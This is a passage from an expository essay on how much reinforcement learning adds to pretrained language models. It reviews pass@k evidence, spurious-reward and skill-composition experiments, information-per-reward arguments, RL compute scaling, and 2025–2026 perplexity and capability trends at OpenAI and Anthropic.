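The answers also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although the reward included no bonus for length. The model checked its results and tried other approaches more often, and at one point it suddenly began using the word "wait" more. Checking probably became more common because answers that include a check are right slightly more often, so updates over many groups of answers reinforced it. Length and accuracy both jumped again late in training, when the developers doubled the maximum length.

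Reinforcement learning did not have to produce this reasoning from scratch, although DeepSeek presents it as the result of pure reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that the base model was trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, which included many written-out chains of reasoning. Some web pages in the training text also contained answers by OpenAI's models, though the developers hadn't added these on purpose.

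To test whether text from earlier reasoning models explained the result, the developers repeated the reinforcement learning on Qwen2-Math-7B, which was released the month before OpenAI's first reasoning model. It then scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for a version given ordinary instruction training. So a base model doesn't need text from earlier reasoning models to benefit from reward, though it may still need reasoning written by people.

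The choice of base model also mattered. DeepSeek first tried models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, but they made no meaningful progress on the AIME and tended to repeat themselves as their answers got longer. Larger models improved, but size can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen2-Math, which specialises in mathematics, also improved with only 7 billion parameters.

### Could the base model already do it?

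R1-Zero's rise on the AIME measures how often a single attempt succeeds, but the base model might have solved the same problems if it had many attempts. Researchers test this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. In practice they generate $n$ answers to each problem, count the correct ones, $c$, and calculate the chance that a random selection of $k$ answers would include a correct one:

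$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

averaged over all the problems.

Suppose the base model solves each of two test problems 2% of the time. After training on reward, it solves the first problem 60% of the time and never solves the second.

| | pass@1 | pass@128 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training on reward | 2% | 92% |
| After training on reward | 30% | 50% |

The trained model's success rate on a single attempt is fifteen times the base model's. The base model overtakes it at about 35 attempts. With 128 attempts, the base model would probably solve both problems and the trained model only one.

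Yue, Chen and colleagues at Tsinghua University (2025) found this pattern in real models. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, they compared models before and after training on reward in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. The trained models did better when given one attempt at each problem, but the original models generally caught up and overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts.

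In one experiment the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level mathematics, and tested it on another 821.

| Training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@256, training problems | pass@1, new problems | pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
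| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the later gain in pass@1 was on the training problems, and the number of new problems the model could solve at all fell.

On the 2024 AIME, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The version trained with reinforcement learning solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved one that its starting model never had, but failed four that its starting model had solved. The researchers also measured how likely the base model was to write the trained model's solutions to two problems, and these looked like solutions it would often produce. Making the trained model's choices more random, to match the variety of the base model's answers, made up only part of the difference in problems solved.

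One objection is that a model given many attempts could guess the right answer. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and each model had 1,024 attempts at each problem on that test. That many random guesses would include the right answer about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind the rarest correct answers. For the hardest AIME problems, they found at least one valid derivation by the base model in five of six clear cases, and by the trained model in four of six.

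Even so, a solution counted as "valid" can contain errors. In one of the paper's examples, the base model reaches the right answer, 73, through two slips that cancel out. It adds four numbers to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, and later writes 805 instead of 905. The model has the right equation, so it isn't guessing, but checking only the final answer wouldn't reveal the errors. Programs are much harder to get right by luck because they have to pass several tests, and the curves crossed on programming problems too.

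The narrowing was modest. On the training problems, pass@256 fell by three points while pass@1 more than quadrupled. With another algorithm, Reinforce++, pass@256 ended slightly above the base model's. The stronger finding is that pass@256 barely rose, which counts against the added-signal claim for this kind of training.

Reinforcement learning still matters if it only makes a model's right answers more frequent. When nobody can tell which of a model's answers is right, a model that is right once in fifty attempts is nearly useless, but one that is right 60% of the time is not. This improvement counts as "no new ability" only if ability is defined as whatever a model gets right at least once.

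### Gains that depend on what is already there

If reward mainly strengthens existing behaviour, the same training should help some base models much more than others. Kanishk Gandhi and colleagues tested this in 2025 with Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. They trained two models of similar size, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, with the same reinforcement learning. Qwen reached about 60% accuracy, while Llama levelled off at about 30%.

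Before reinforcement learning, Qwen already tended to check its results, back up from dead ends and set itself intermediate goals, while Llama seldom did. When the researchers first trained Llama on examples of these habits, it then improved about as much as Qwen with reinforcement learning, even if the solutions in the examples were wrong. So Llama had lacked a way of working, which it learned by imitation and could then use to improve through reward.

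In *Spurious Rewards*, published the same year, Rulin Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards unrelated to whether its answers were right. Random rewards raised its score on a standard mathematics test by about 21 percentage points, compared with about 29 for rewarding correct answers. Unrelated rewards did little for Llama and OLMo models.

Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the model can't have learned any from them. The researchers traced the effect partly to the limit that GRPO puts on each update, which tends to reinforce whatever the model already does most. This Qwen model often reasons by writing computer code, and its answers tend to be better when it does. Training made it write code more often. A rise in a model's score after reinforcement learning is therefore weak evidence that the model learned something from the reward, especially if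 the experiment uses only Qwen models and has no control with a meaningless reward.

### Evidence for new abilities

Several researchers have nevertheless found gains that are hard to explain as better use of old abilities. The negative results may have come from training that was too short and too narrow. In a 2025 experiment called ProRL, Nvidia researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on about 136,000 problems, including mathematics, code, science questions and logic puzzles. Its average score rose by about 55 percentage points on the logic puzzles, compared with about 15 in mathematics. On some types of puzzle where the starting model had failed every attempt, the trained model solved nearly every problem.

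The size of the gains is consistent with reinforcement learning adding more where pretraining supplied less. But the starting model had already learned to imitate answers from DeepSeek-R1, so the experiment did not test what reward adds to a plain base model. Some of the improvement on puzzles may have come from learning how to present the answer.

Long training runs are hard to keep stable. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes a run in which the score on programming problems suddenly collapsed. The researchers recovered by clearing the optimiser's record of past updates and penalising drift from the current model instead of from the earlier reference model.

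#### Combining skills

A cleaner test uses skills that a model can't have learned in pretraining. Lifan Yuan and colleagues (2025) invented functions that change strings of letters, and gave the functions meaningless names. They taught a model each function separately, then rewarded it for applying two in a row. The model learned to do this, solved problems that chained more functions than it had trained on, and transferred the skill of combining to a different kind of task.

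*OMEGA* (2025) reports less success. Models trained with reward on separate mathematical skills became good at each one, often scoring above 69%, but almost always failed at problems that required combining two of them. On problems that required a new kind of strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings.

Yuan and colleagues rewarded models for combining skills, whereas the training problems in OMEGA's test never required combining them, so the reward did not favour learning to do so. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) supports this explanation. It found that training on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, but training on separate skills may not be enough for a model to learn to combine them.

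But rewarding the combination doesn't always work either. In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model had to solve a chain of algebra problems, using each result in the next. Reward taught it to handle three to five parts if it had first imitated some solutions with two parts. When it had imitated only single problems, the same reward produced no improvement, although the model had all the separate skills.

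#### Agents that search

In most of these experiments, the model gives one answer to a self-contained question. *KARL* (Databricks AI Research, 2026) describes models trained to search through large document collections, sometimes for up to 200 steps. The base model was GLM 4.5 Air, and the only tool was a search engine. The score of one version, trained on questions that required a report drawn from biomedical papers, rose from 66 to 85 over three rounds.

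The researchers measured the best score among $k$ attempts, the counterpart of pass@k for answers that can be partly right. Training raised this score for every $k$ up to 16. After three rounds, the trained model's best of two attempts beat the base model's best of 16.

They also tracked individual questions in a second version, trained to identify a person or thing from several clues. The base model failed some of these questions in all 16 attempts. The researchers left those questions out of the training, and after a round of it the new model solved 37.2% of them at least once.

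That figure needs a control. A model with a 5% chance of solving a question on each attempt will fail 16 times in a row 44% of the time. Without any training, it would still have a 56% chance of solving the question at least once in 16 more attempts. The curves are better evidence, but they stop at 16 attempts, and in mathematics the base models often needed far more than that to catch up.

KARL's training also improved a skill that the reward never measured directly. When the record of a search got too long, the model had to summarise it before continuing, but its reward depended only on the final answer. When the researchers later had the trained model write the summaries while the untrained model still did the searching, accuracy rose from 44% to 54%. Learning to keep the useful parts of the record because this leads to better answers is the kind of effect that Silver and colleagues predicted,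 although the model could already write summaries before this training.

#### Reward early in pretraining

Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, asked how much training on prediction a model needs before reward becomes useful. They pretrained a model with a billion parameters on 50 billion tokens, saved copies along the way, and trained each copy on reward for solving primary-school word problems. For the copy saved after only 4 billion tokens, reward raised accuracy from about 2% to about 18%, though some runs did not improve, depending on the random seed. For the copy saved after 10 billion tokens, training directly on reward worked as well as the usual method of imitating solutions first and then training on reward.

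Direct training also raised pass@32, so the model became more reliable and could solve more problems. When the researchers applied reward after imitation, pass@1 rose but pass@32 fell slightly. They concluded that imitation causes the narrowing that others had attributed to reward.

This explanation is probably too simple. In their mathematics experiments, Yue and colleagues applied reward directly to base models, with no imitation stage, and still found narrowing. The number of attempts also differs. An early copy of a small model has a lot of room to improve at 32 attempts, while Yue and colleagues often saw the curves for the base and reward-trained models cross only at tens or hundreds of attempts. Bansal and colleagues found that imitating about 23 different solutions to each problem gave a higher pass@32 than reward did, so varied examples can widen what a model can do more than reward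 does.

Direct training on reward worked less well on harder, competition-style problems. Making the model four times larger raised its scores but barely changed the gain from reward training. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematics and reasoning to the pretraining text increased that gain considerably. This fits DeepSeek's experience with small models, and suggests that how much a model can gain from reward training depends heavily on its pretraining text.

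### Which solutions are within reach

Qu (2026) argues in *Primitives and Paths* that whether reward creates abilities depends on whether the base model can carry out each part of a solution when told to, and whether it ever produces a complete solution in a realistic number of attempts.

If a pretrained model already produces complete solutions, reward should mostly make them more frequent. If the model has the parts of a solution but hardly ever combines them, reward may produce something new, provided the model produces at least a few complete solutions during training. If the model lacks some of the parts, reward alone is unlikely to help, and the model first needs more text or examples.

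Qu tested this on strings of five digits with two operations. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds 3 to the first digit, keeping only the last digit of the sum. For example, applying them in that order turns 48213 into 82134 and then into 12134. Each problem combined two to four operations, and the model got a reward only if every intermediate step was right. The table shows results for Qwen3-1.7B.

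| What the model learned by imitation | pass@1 before reward | pass@1 after | pass@64 before reward | pass@64 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One operation | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both, separately | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both, then 100 combinations | 6.4% | 45.2% | 18.0% | 48.2% |
| Both, then 300 combinations | 75.1% | 98.8% | 89.3% | 100% |

In the second row, the model carried out each operation perfectly but never combined them correctly, so there were no successes to reward. In the third row, a hundred examples were enough for the model to succeed occasionally. Reward then increased pass@64 as well as pass@1, so it can extend what a model can do in 64 attempts.

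A few early successes were apparently enough for another model, Gemma-3-1B, to start learning from reward. It too had learned the operations only separately and solved none of the test problems before reward, yet it averaged 48% afterwards. This seemed to contradict the earlier result until Qu found in the records that the model had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts each. A few lucky successes that a test doesn't detect can decide whether a model learns to combine operations, which may explain why Yuan and colleagues succeeded in teaching this and others failed.

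The experiment supports the importance of complete solutions much more strongly than the importance of parts. Some models learned the second operation only inside combinations. They almost always failed to perform it alone, but still improved with reward. Qu concedes that no one has yet shown that measuring the parts improves predictions. The results also come from small models on one artificial task, with 150 training updates.

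Li and Liu (2026) reach a similar position by theory in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*. They say that training elicits an ability if it makes the model more likely to do something it could already do within a practical budget of attempts, and creates one if it brings something new within that budget. They need the budget because a language model gives almost every text some tiny probability, so strictly speaking it can already write almost anything.

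If training maximises reward while penalising distance from the base model, the best possible result is

$$q(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z}\, p_0(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{R(x, y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $p_0$ is the base model's probability for answer $y$ to question $x$, $R$ is the reward, $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the reward is 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, and $\beta$ is 0.1. Right answers then become about 22,000 times more likely relative to wrong ones. If the base model was right once in a thousand attempts, it will now be right 96% of the time. If it was right once in a billion attempts, it will be right about 0.002% of the time.

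In practice the penalty can be much weaker than this. For R1-Zero, $\beta$ was 0.001, and the developers replaced the reference model every 400 steps, so under the formula even an answer that started with a one-in-a-billion probability could have become dominant. The real limit was that the model had to produce the answer at least once during training.

Li and Liu think reward creates abilities mainly when developers combine it with something that changes what the model tries, such as a search procedure, tools, or feedback on intermediate steps. Their position paper has no experiments, but KARL fits their description because each search gives the model text it didn't have before.

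Strengthening old abilities can also lead to new ones without any such help. Suppose a model gets each step of a proof right half the time. It will complete a ten-step proof about once in a thousand attempts, which is often enough for it to learn from reward, but a thirty-step proof only once in a billion. If training on ten-step proofs raises its success rate to 95% per step, it should complete thirty-step proofs 21% of the time, even though each update only made an existing behaviour more likely. Real steps aren't equally hard or independent, but in *Select and Improve*, practice starting from two-part chains led to longer ones, which suggests that something like this can happen.

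The added-signal claim is too broad to be simply true or false. Reward seems able to take a model slightly beyond what it already manages occasionally, and each gain can make another possible. The experiments haven't shown how far this can go.

### Reward during pretraining

The usual order, with prediction first and reward afterwards, is only a convention. A few methods let a model reason before it predicts the next piece of ordinary text, and reward it if the reasoning helps. In *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (Dong and colleagues, 2025), the reward depends on whether the model then predicts the next token correctly. A method called RLP, by Ali Hatamizadeh and colleagues, compares the probability of the true next token with and without the reasoning:

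$$r = \log p(\text{next token} \mid \text{text, reasoning}) - \log p(\text{next token} \mid \text{text})$$

For example, a model completing the text "three plates at £4 each cost £" might give "12" a probability of 0.3 straight away and 0.9 after writing "3 × 4 = 12". Its reward is then log(0.9/0.3), or about 1.1. If bad reasoning lowers the probability to 0.1 instead, the reward is about −1.1. Because the reward isn't limited to 0 or 1, the model can learn even when none of its attempts is fully successful. It can also learn from any text, not just problems with known answers.

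These methods are hard to assign to either side of the dispute. The model learns how to reason by trial and error, but its reward measures how well it predicts what people wrote. So far, developers have applied these methods to models that could already predict text well.

Bansal and colleagues tried a simpler mixture. At each step they averaged an update from reward with an update from imitating solutions. This gave the highest pass@32 among the methods they tried that used one solution per problem, but a lower pass@1 than reward or imitation alone. Reward and prediction seem to contribute different things, at least in this small model.

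The stages also mix less deliberately, when a model learns by prediction from text that a reward-trained model wrote. Yue and colleagues found that a model trained to imitate a stronger reasoning model learns to solve problems that its base model could not. In DeepSeek's tests, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on R1's answers scored 72.6% on the AIME, against 47.0% for a model of the same size trained directly with reward. Reward had helped to shape R1's answers, and the smaller model learned to produce such answers by prediction. As more text by reward-trained models appears on the web, newer base models will learn from it too. Their abilities will then no longer come only from predicting human writing, which makes it harder to interpret a comparison between a base model and its reward-trained version.

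### Problems a model sets itself

Training on verifiable rewards normally requires a large supply of problems with known answers. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Andrew Zhao and colleagues removed this requirement by having one model both set the problems and solve them. In each problem, the model must work out a short Python program's output from its input, find an input that gives a certain output, or write a program that fits some examples. A computer runs the programs to check the answers.

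The model earns a reward of 1 for each correct solution. For setting a problem, its reward is

$$r = 1 - (\text{average success rate})$$

unless its attempts to solve the problem all succeed or all fail, in which case the reward is 0. A problem that it solves once in four attempts therefore earns 0.75. This keeps the problems difficult but possible, and avoids groups of answers from which the model would learn nothing. XLand's designers had a similar aim when they generated games to suit their agents' current ability.

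The researchers started with a single trivial program, which returns its input. Their 7-billion-parameter coding model improved by an average of about 10 percentage points on standard programming and mathematics tests. It improved more in mathematics than in programming, although it had practised only on programs.

The "zero" in the name means only that the training used no problems from outside. The model had already learned from text what a Python program looks like, what its commands do, and how people work through a problem in writing. The gains also depended on the starting model, at about 6 points for one with 3 billion parameters and 13 for one with 14 billion, but only about 3 for a Llama model with 8 billion. AlphaZero could start with random weights because any legal move was a valid attempt. A language model with random weights would first have to write a working program by chance,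 much like Alexander's imaginary agent guessing at sums.

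## How much reward teaches, and its share of recent progress

When a language model writes a program that passes its tests, the reward shows only that the whole program worked. A model that learns to predict someone else's program gets a correction at every token. Because of this difference, critics of reinforcement learning think reward plays only a small part in producing intelligence.

In a 2016 talk, LeCun compared learning to a cake, with learning to predict as the cake itself, learning from labelled examples as the icing, and reinforcement learning as the cherry. He based this on how much information each kind of training supplies. He estimated that reward gives a few bits for some attempts, a label gives 10 to 10,000 bits per example, and predicting the missing parts of a video gives millions.

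Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, made a similar complaint in a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. A model may spend a minute trying several approaches to a problem, but the only feedback is whether its final answer was right. Training uses this one result to make everything the model wrote more or less likely, including the mistaken steps. Karpathy called this "sucking supervision through a straw", though he thought earlier methods, which only imitated people, were worse.

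### Bits per attempt

A learner can't get more information out of a reward than the reward contains. If an attempt earns 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, the reward contains on average

$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p) \text{ bits}$$

| Success rate | Bits per attempt, at most |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 10% or 90% | 0.47 |
| 1% or 99% | 0.08 |
| 0.1% | 0.011 |

The length of an attempt does not affect how much information the reward provides. At a success rate of 1%, a success provides 6.6 bits because it is so unexpected, but the model needs about a hundred attempts to get one and learns almost nothing from each failure.

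Text carries much more information than a pass-or-fail reward. In Greene's compression test, a large Qwen3 model needed 0.60 bits to encode each byte of unseen news. An English token is about four bytes long, so each token carried about 2.4 bits for that model, and a 1,000-token article would carry about 2,400. The reward for an attempt of the same length carries at most 1 bit. For an attempt of a million tokens, the ratio is 2.4 million to one. In his 2025 essay *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord similarly estimated that moving from next-token prediction to reinforcement learning cuts the information a model can learn from, per hour of training, by a factor of between 1,000 and 1,000,000.

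If reward carries so little information, very few weights should be enough to store what a model learns from it. John Schulman and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab tested this in *LoRA Without Regret* (2025). LoRA trains a model by freezing its weights and adding a small number of new ones. The researchers trained a Llama model with 8 billion weights on about 10,000 mathematics problems, with 32 attempts at each, which gives about 320,000 bits at one bit per attempt. Their smallest LoRA had about 3 million new weights, and it learned from reward as well as a version in which all the model's weights could change. When they trained models to imitate large sets of examples instead, small LoRAs fell behind.

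The information argument predicts this result. The result could also occur because reward mostly redirects abilities the model already has, and redirecting them takes only a simple change to the weights. Both explanations could be true.

### The cost of blind search

The bit count assumes that the model sometimes succeeds. A model with random weights and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would have a 1 in 50,000¹⁰ chance, or about 1 in 10⁴⁷, of producing a particular ten-token answer. At a trillion attempts per second, that would take around 3 × 10²⁷ years. Most questions have more than one acceptable answer, but even ten billion acceptable wordings would only improve the odds to about 1 in 10³⁷.

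A pretrained model that gives each correct token a probability of one half produces the same answer on average once in 1,024 attempts. Picking out the answer takes 156 bits for the random model and 10 bits for the pretrained one, so prediction has already supplied 146 bits and reward has to supply only the remaining 10. Without those 146 bits, the model would almost never produce the right answer, so there would be nothing to reward.

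Blind search is hopeless because the reward comes only at the end. If the model earned a reward for each correct token, it could find the first in at most 50,000 tries, then the second, and so on, for a total of at most 500,000. But anyone giving that reward would have to know the answer, and could show it to the model instead.

### What the count leaves out

The comparison with text exaggerates how much a model learns from text. Much of a model's loss on a news article comes from details nobody could have predicted, such as the name of a witness, and the model gains little from them. It can learn only the part of the loss that further training would remove. Suppose a model's loss is 2.41 bits per token and would level off at 2.40. It then has about 10 bits left to learn from 1,000 tokens of text, not 2,400, and some of those may be about trivial details such as punctuation. Total loss is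 a much better estimate at the start of training, because a random model's loss is 15.6 bits per token and training can remove most of it. Prediction's advantage over reward is therefore enormous early in training and much smaller later, when developers usually introduce reward.

Reward can also come more than once per attempt. A checker that marks each of twenty steps right or wrong can supply up to 20 bits. Search can also provide information at many points in an attempt, without a checker. In the earlier AlphaZero example, the network gave a bishop sacrifice a probability of 10%, and search raised it to 60%. The difference between the two sets of probabilities is about 1.1 bits, for one of the many positions in a game. The extra information comes from calculation using the rules and the value function.

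The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compared sparse and dense feedback directly, starting with a model of 8 billion parameters that scored 55.0% on the 2024 AIME. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% and took 17,920 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is an hour's work by one chip). In the other version, the model also wrote its own answers, but learned to match the probabilities that a larger "teacher" model gave for every token. This raised the score to 74.4% in 1,800 GPU-hours. The comparison is strong evidence that sparse feedback is an inefficient way to learn what a teacher model can already do. It doesn't show how to produce the first teacher, and reinforcement learning had helped to train this one.

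A reward-seeking agent also sees things, and the limit of one bit applies only to its score. When the kitchen robot drops a plate, its cameras record where the pieces go, and an agent with a memory can use what it sees in the same attempt. But if reward alone changes its weights, what it saw will have a lasting effect only so far as it helps to explain or predict reward. The DreamerV3 agents that couldn't learn from reconstructing images had this weakness. This reply to the one-bit argument therefore supports Silver and colleagues' looser conjecture more than the sole-signal claim.

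Finally, the few bits that reward supplies may be the important ones. Twenty bits are enough to pick out one of a million ways of working. Schulman and colleagues point out that R1-Zero's 5.3 million answers during reinforcement learning supplied at most 5.3 million bits, or about 660 kilobytes. Its pretraining text contained several million times as much, at 2.4 bits per token. Yet its accuracy on the AIME rose fivefold during the reinforcement learning.

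The count limits how much information a model can get from reward, but not how much it can improve. R1-Zero can't have learned a large body of unfamiliar mathematics from 660 kilobytes of right-or-wrong feedback, but it can easily have learned to check its work. AlphaZero is a harder case for the critics, because it had no pretraining to redirect. It learned to outplay every human at chess from 44 million games against itself, whose results contained at most about 9 megabytes of information. But it also had the exact rules, so it could work out the rest by computing. Computing can't reveal many of the facts about a kitchen, such as where a particular family keeps its plates. If an agent had to learn a billion bits (125 megabytes) of such facts from pass-or-fail rewards alone, it would need at least a billion attempts.

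### What more computing power buys

Developers have greatly increased the computing power they use for reinforcement learning. According to DeepSeek's published figures, R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took about 101,000 GPU-hours, roughly 4% of the 2.66 million used to pretrain its base model. For DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, the company reported a post-training budget more than 10% as large as the one for pretraining. A commenter on the forum post *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* guessed that Grok 4, xAI's model from mid-2025, used almost as much computing power for reinforcement learning as for pretraining.

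OpenAI and Anthropic haven't published a comparable split for their 2026 models. Anthropic has disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 each took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The company also spends heavily on experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning, so a figure for one training run leaves out much of what went into developing the model.

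Reinforcement learning wouldn't teach a model as much with the same compute, since it uses much of that compute to generate attempts. In a second essay, *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Ord examined the charts OpenAI published for o1, its first reasoning model. He estimated that it took about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning to get the same improvement as letting the model think 100 times longer.

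He also argued that the early gains were cheap because reinforcement learning cost so little compared with pretraining, which can't last as it is scaled up. When reinforcement learning costs 1% as much as pretraining, a tenfold increase adds about 9% to the total cost. Once the two cost the same, the same increase multiplies the total by 5.5. The commenter on Grok 4 similarly expects that, if this catch-up with pretraining ends soon, it will have been a one-time gain that moved the trend in AI abilities forward by less than a year.

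A more careful study is *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), which introduced a training recipe called ScaleRL. The researchers used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to find out how the pass rate on held-out problems depends on compute $C$. An S-shaped curve fitted well:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $R_0$ is the starting pass rate, $A$ is the ceiling, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half the possible gain, and $B$ sets how steep the curve is.

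With made-up values of 30% for the starting pass rate, 61% for the ceiling, 2,000 GPU-hours for the midpoint and $B = 1$, such a curve gives a pass rate of 45.5% after 2,000 GPU-hours. Ten times more compute raises it to 58.2%, and another tenfold increase raises it to only 60.7%.

Khatri and colleagues used the early part of a training run to predict the model's later scores, in runs of up to 100,000 GPU-hours. Many details of the algorithm changed only how fast a model approached its maximum score, but some changed the maximum. For example, calculating the model's final layer with higher numerical precision raised the maximum from 52% to 61%. A larger base model also had a higher maximum, and it passed the smaller model's final score with about a sixth of the reinforcement learning.

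Such a ceiling is specific to one base model, one training recipe and one set of problems, so it isn't a limit on reward in general. Allowing longer answers also raised it. Still, it suggests that more of the same training on a fixed base model won't keep producing steady gains.

### The flat years

If prediction is the source of intelligence, models should improve mainly when their base models predict better. Researchers could say little about whether this was true of the leading closed models until November 2026, when Pachocki published OpenAI's log-perplexity figures to support his view that developers' other methods mostly make use of a trained predictor. The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same code from OpenAI's codebase, which the company had kept out of training.

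机器之心 reports some of these figures next to Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one capability score.

| Model | Log-perplexity of its base model | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

A log-perplexity of 0.904 means the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 40%, and 0.761 means about 47%.

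o3 predicts code about as well as GPT-4o but scores 22 points higher. It also scores 12 points higher than GPT-4.5, which predicts code better. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, credits much of o3's gain to reinforcement learning. That seems right, but o3 also reasons for much longer before it answers, which raises its score. Reinforcement learning taught it to use that time well, so the effects of training and longer reasoning can't be cleanly separated.

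Mowshowitz reads the curve as showing that OpenAI's base models hardly got better at prediction in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. He therefore credits almost all of the company's progress in that period, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, to post-training and reasoning models.

He cautions that OpenAI changed its tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Suppose the total surprise in a file is 900, and the old tokenizer splits the file into 1,000 tokens. The average per token is 0.90. If a new tokenizer splits the file into 900 longer tokens, the average rises to 1.00, although the model predicts the file as well as before. The tokenizer change could therefore hide real progress in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, if OpenAI didn't correct for it. It doesn't affect the comparison of GPT-4o with o1 and o3, which use the same tokenizer.

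The timing also points to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that progress sped up across the industry around the time reasoning models appeared and the leading companies turned to reinforcement learning. But Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* notes that models also began to write out their reasoning and use more compute per answer within the same few months.

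One of the four measures in that analysis, based on WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. In this test, a model has five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning hadn't focused on this kind of setting. If so, the gains from reward were concentrated in the kinds of task that developers had rewarded, and we would hope for broader gains from a source of general intelligence.

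In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that the rate of progress on the ECI roughly doubled at OpenAI in 2024 and at Anthropic only in late 2025. Others had attributed Anthropic's speed-up to coding agents helping with research. He suggests it could simply be the gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, arriving a year later at Anthropic. That may be right, but Anthropic's loss was also falling around that time, so its speed-up is a poor test of what reward can do alone. OpenAI's 2024 speed-up is a better test because its loss hardly moved.

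### Progress at a fixed loss

Ivanov took a more systematic approach with open-weight models, whose base models anyone can test. He used 19 reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, with between 8 billion and a trillion parameters. He measured how well each base model predicted text written after its training data ended, correcting for differences between tokenizers. Then he fitted a formula of the form

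$$\text{ECI} = a + b \times (\text{log-perplexity}) + c \times (\text{release date})$$

The coefficient $c$ measures how much scores rise each year among models whose base models predict equally well. It is estimated at 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, and $c$ is 52% of that, the share given earlier. The formula accounts for 90% of the variation in scores.

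This 52% covers all of post-training and longer thinking, not just reward. But every model in the sample was already a reasoning model, so the estimate leaves out the jump from ordinary chatbots to reasoning models, where reward may have mattered most. Ivanov isn't sure how well the result applies to closed models.

### The steep fall in 2026

OpenAI's curve stopped being flat in early 2026. Cotra and Denain of METR, which evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the figures. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Other fits give ratios from four to ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). An unreleased model from November, which METR left out of the fit, had reached 0.732.

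In *gw's Shortform*, the forum user gw (2026) thinks the steep line has a fairly ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. A model codenamed Spud followed around March 2026, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described it as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If so, the line is steep because delayed progress arrived all together, and the pace may not last. Averaged over the two and a half years between GPT-4o and GPT-6.2 Astra, the fall is about 0.057 a year, less than three times the earlier rate.

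Ord doubts the shape of the curve itself. He objects that OpenAI measured loss on code, while its recent models have trained on a larger share of code, so they could improve on this test without getting better at predicting other data. Raschka also mentions the amount of code in the training mix as a possible source of gains. Mowshowitz thinks the shape is unlikely to be an artefact, but notes that OpenAI itself admits the sample of held-out code is small.

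Ivanov's data reduce this worry a little. He measured loss on web text, code and a miscellaneous set, and the choice made little difference to his result. But he tested open-weight models, and OpenAI could have changed its training mix more than their developers did. Only figures for the same OpenAI models on ordinary prose would settle the question.

Anthropic's figures provide a partial check. They come from different data in different units, so only the shapes of the two curves are comparable. The loss was 0.313 for the first Claude in March 2023, 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026 and 0.225 for an unreleased model that November. It fell by about 0.018 a year in the first of these periods and 0.043 a year in the last. So prediction did improve faster at Anthropic in 2026, but by a factor of about two and a half. Techkoll reports that METR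 thinks the companies differ partly because OpenAI's loss had changed so little before.

### Better prediction without a matching jump in ability

OpenAI's models did not also start improving several times faster on other tests in 2026, as they should have if loss measured intelligence. METR found no break in trend at that point in either the ECI or an index of its own.

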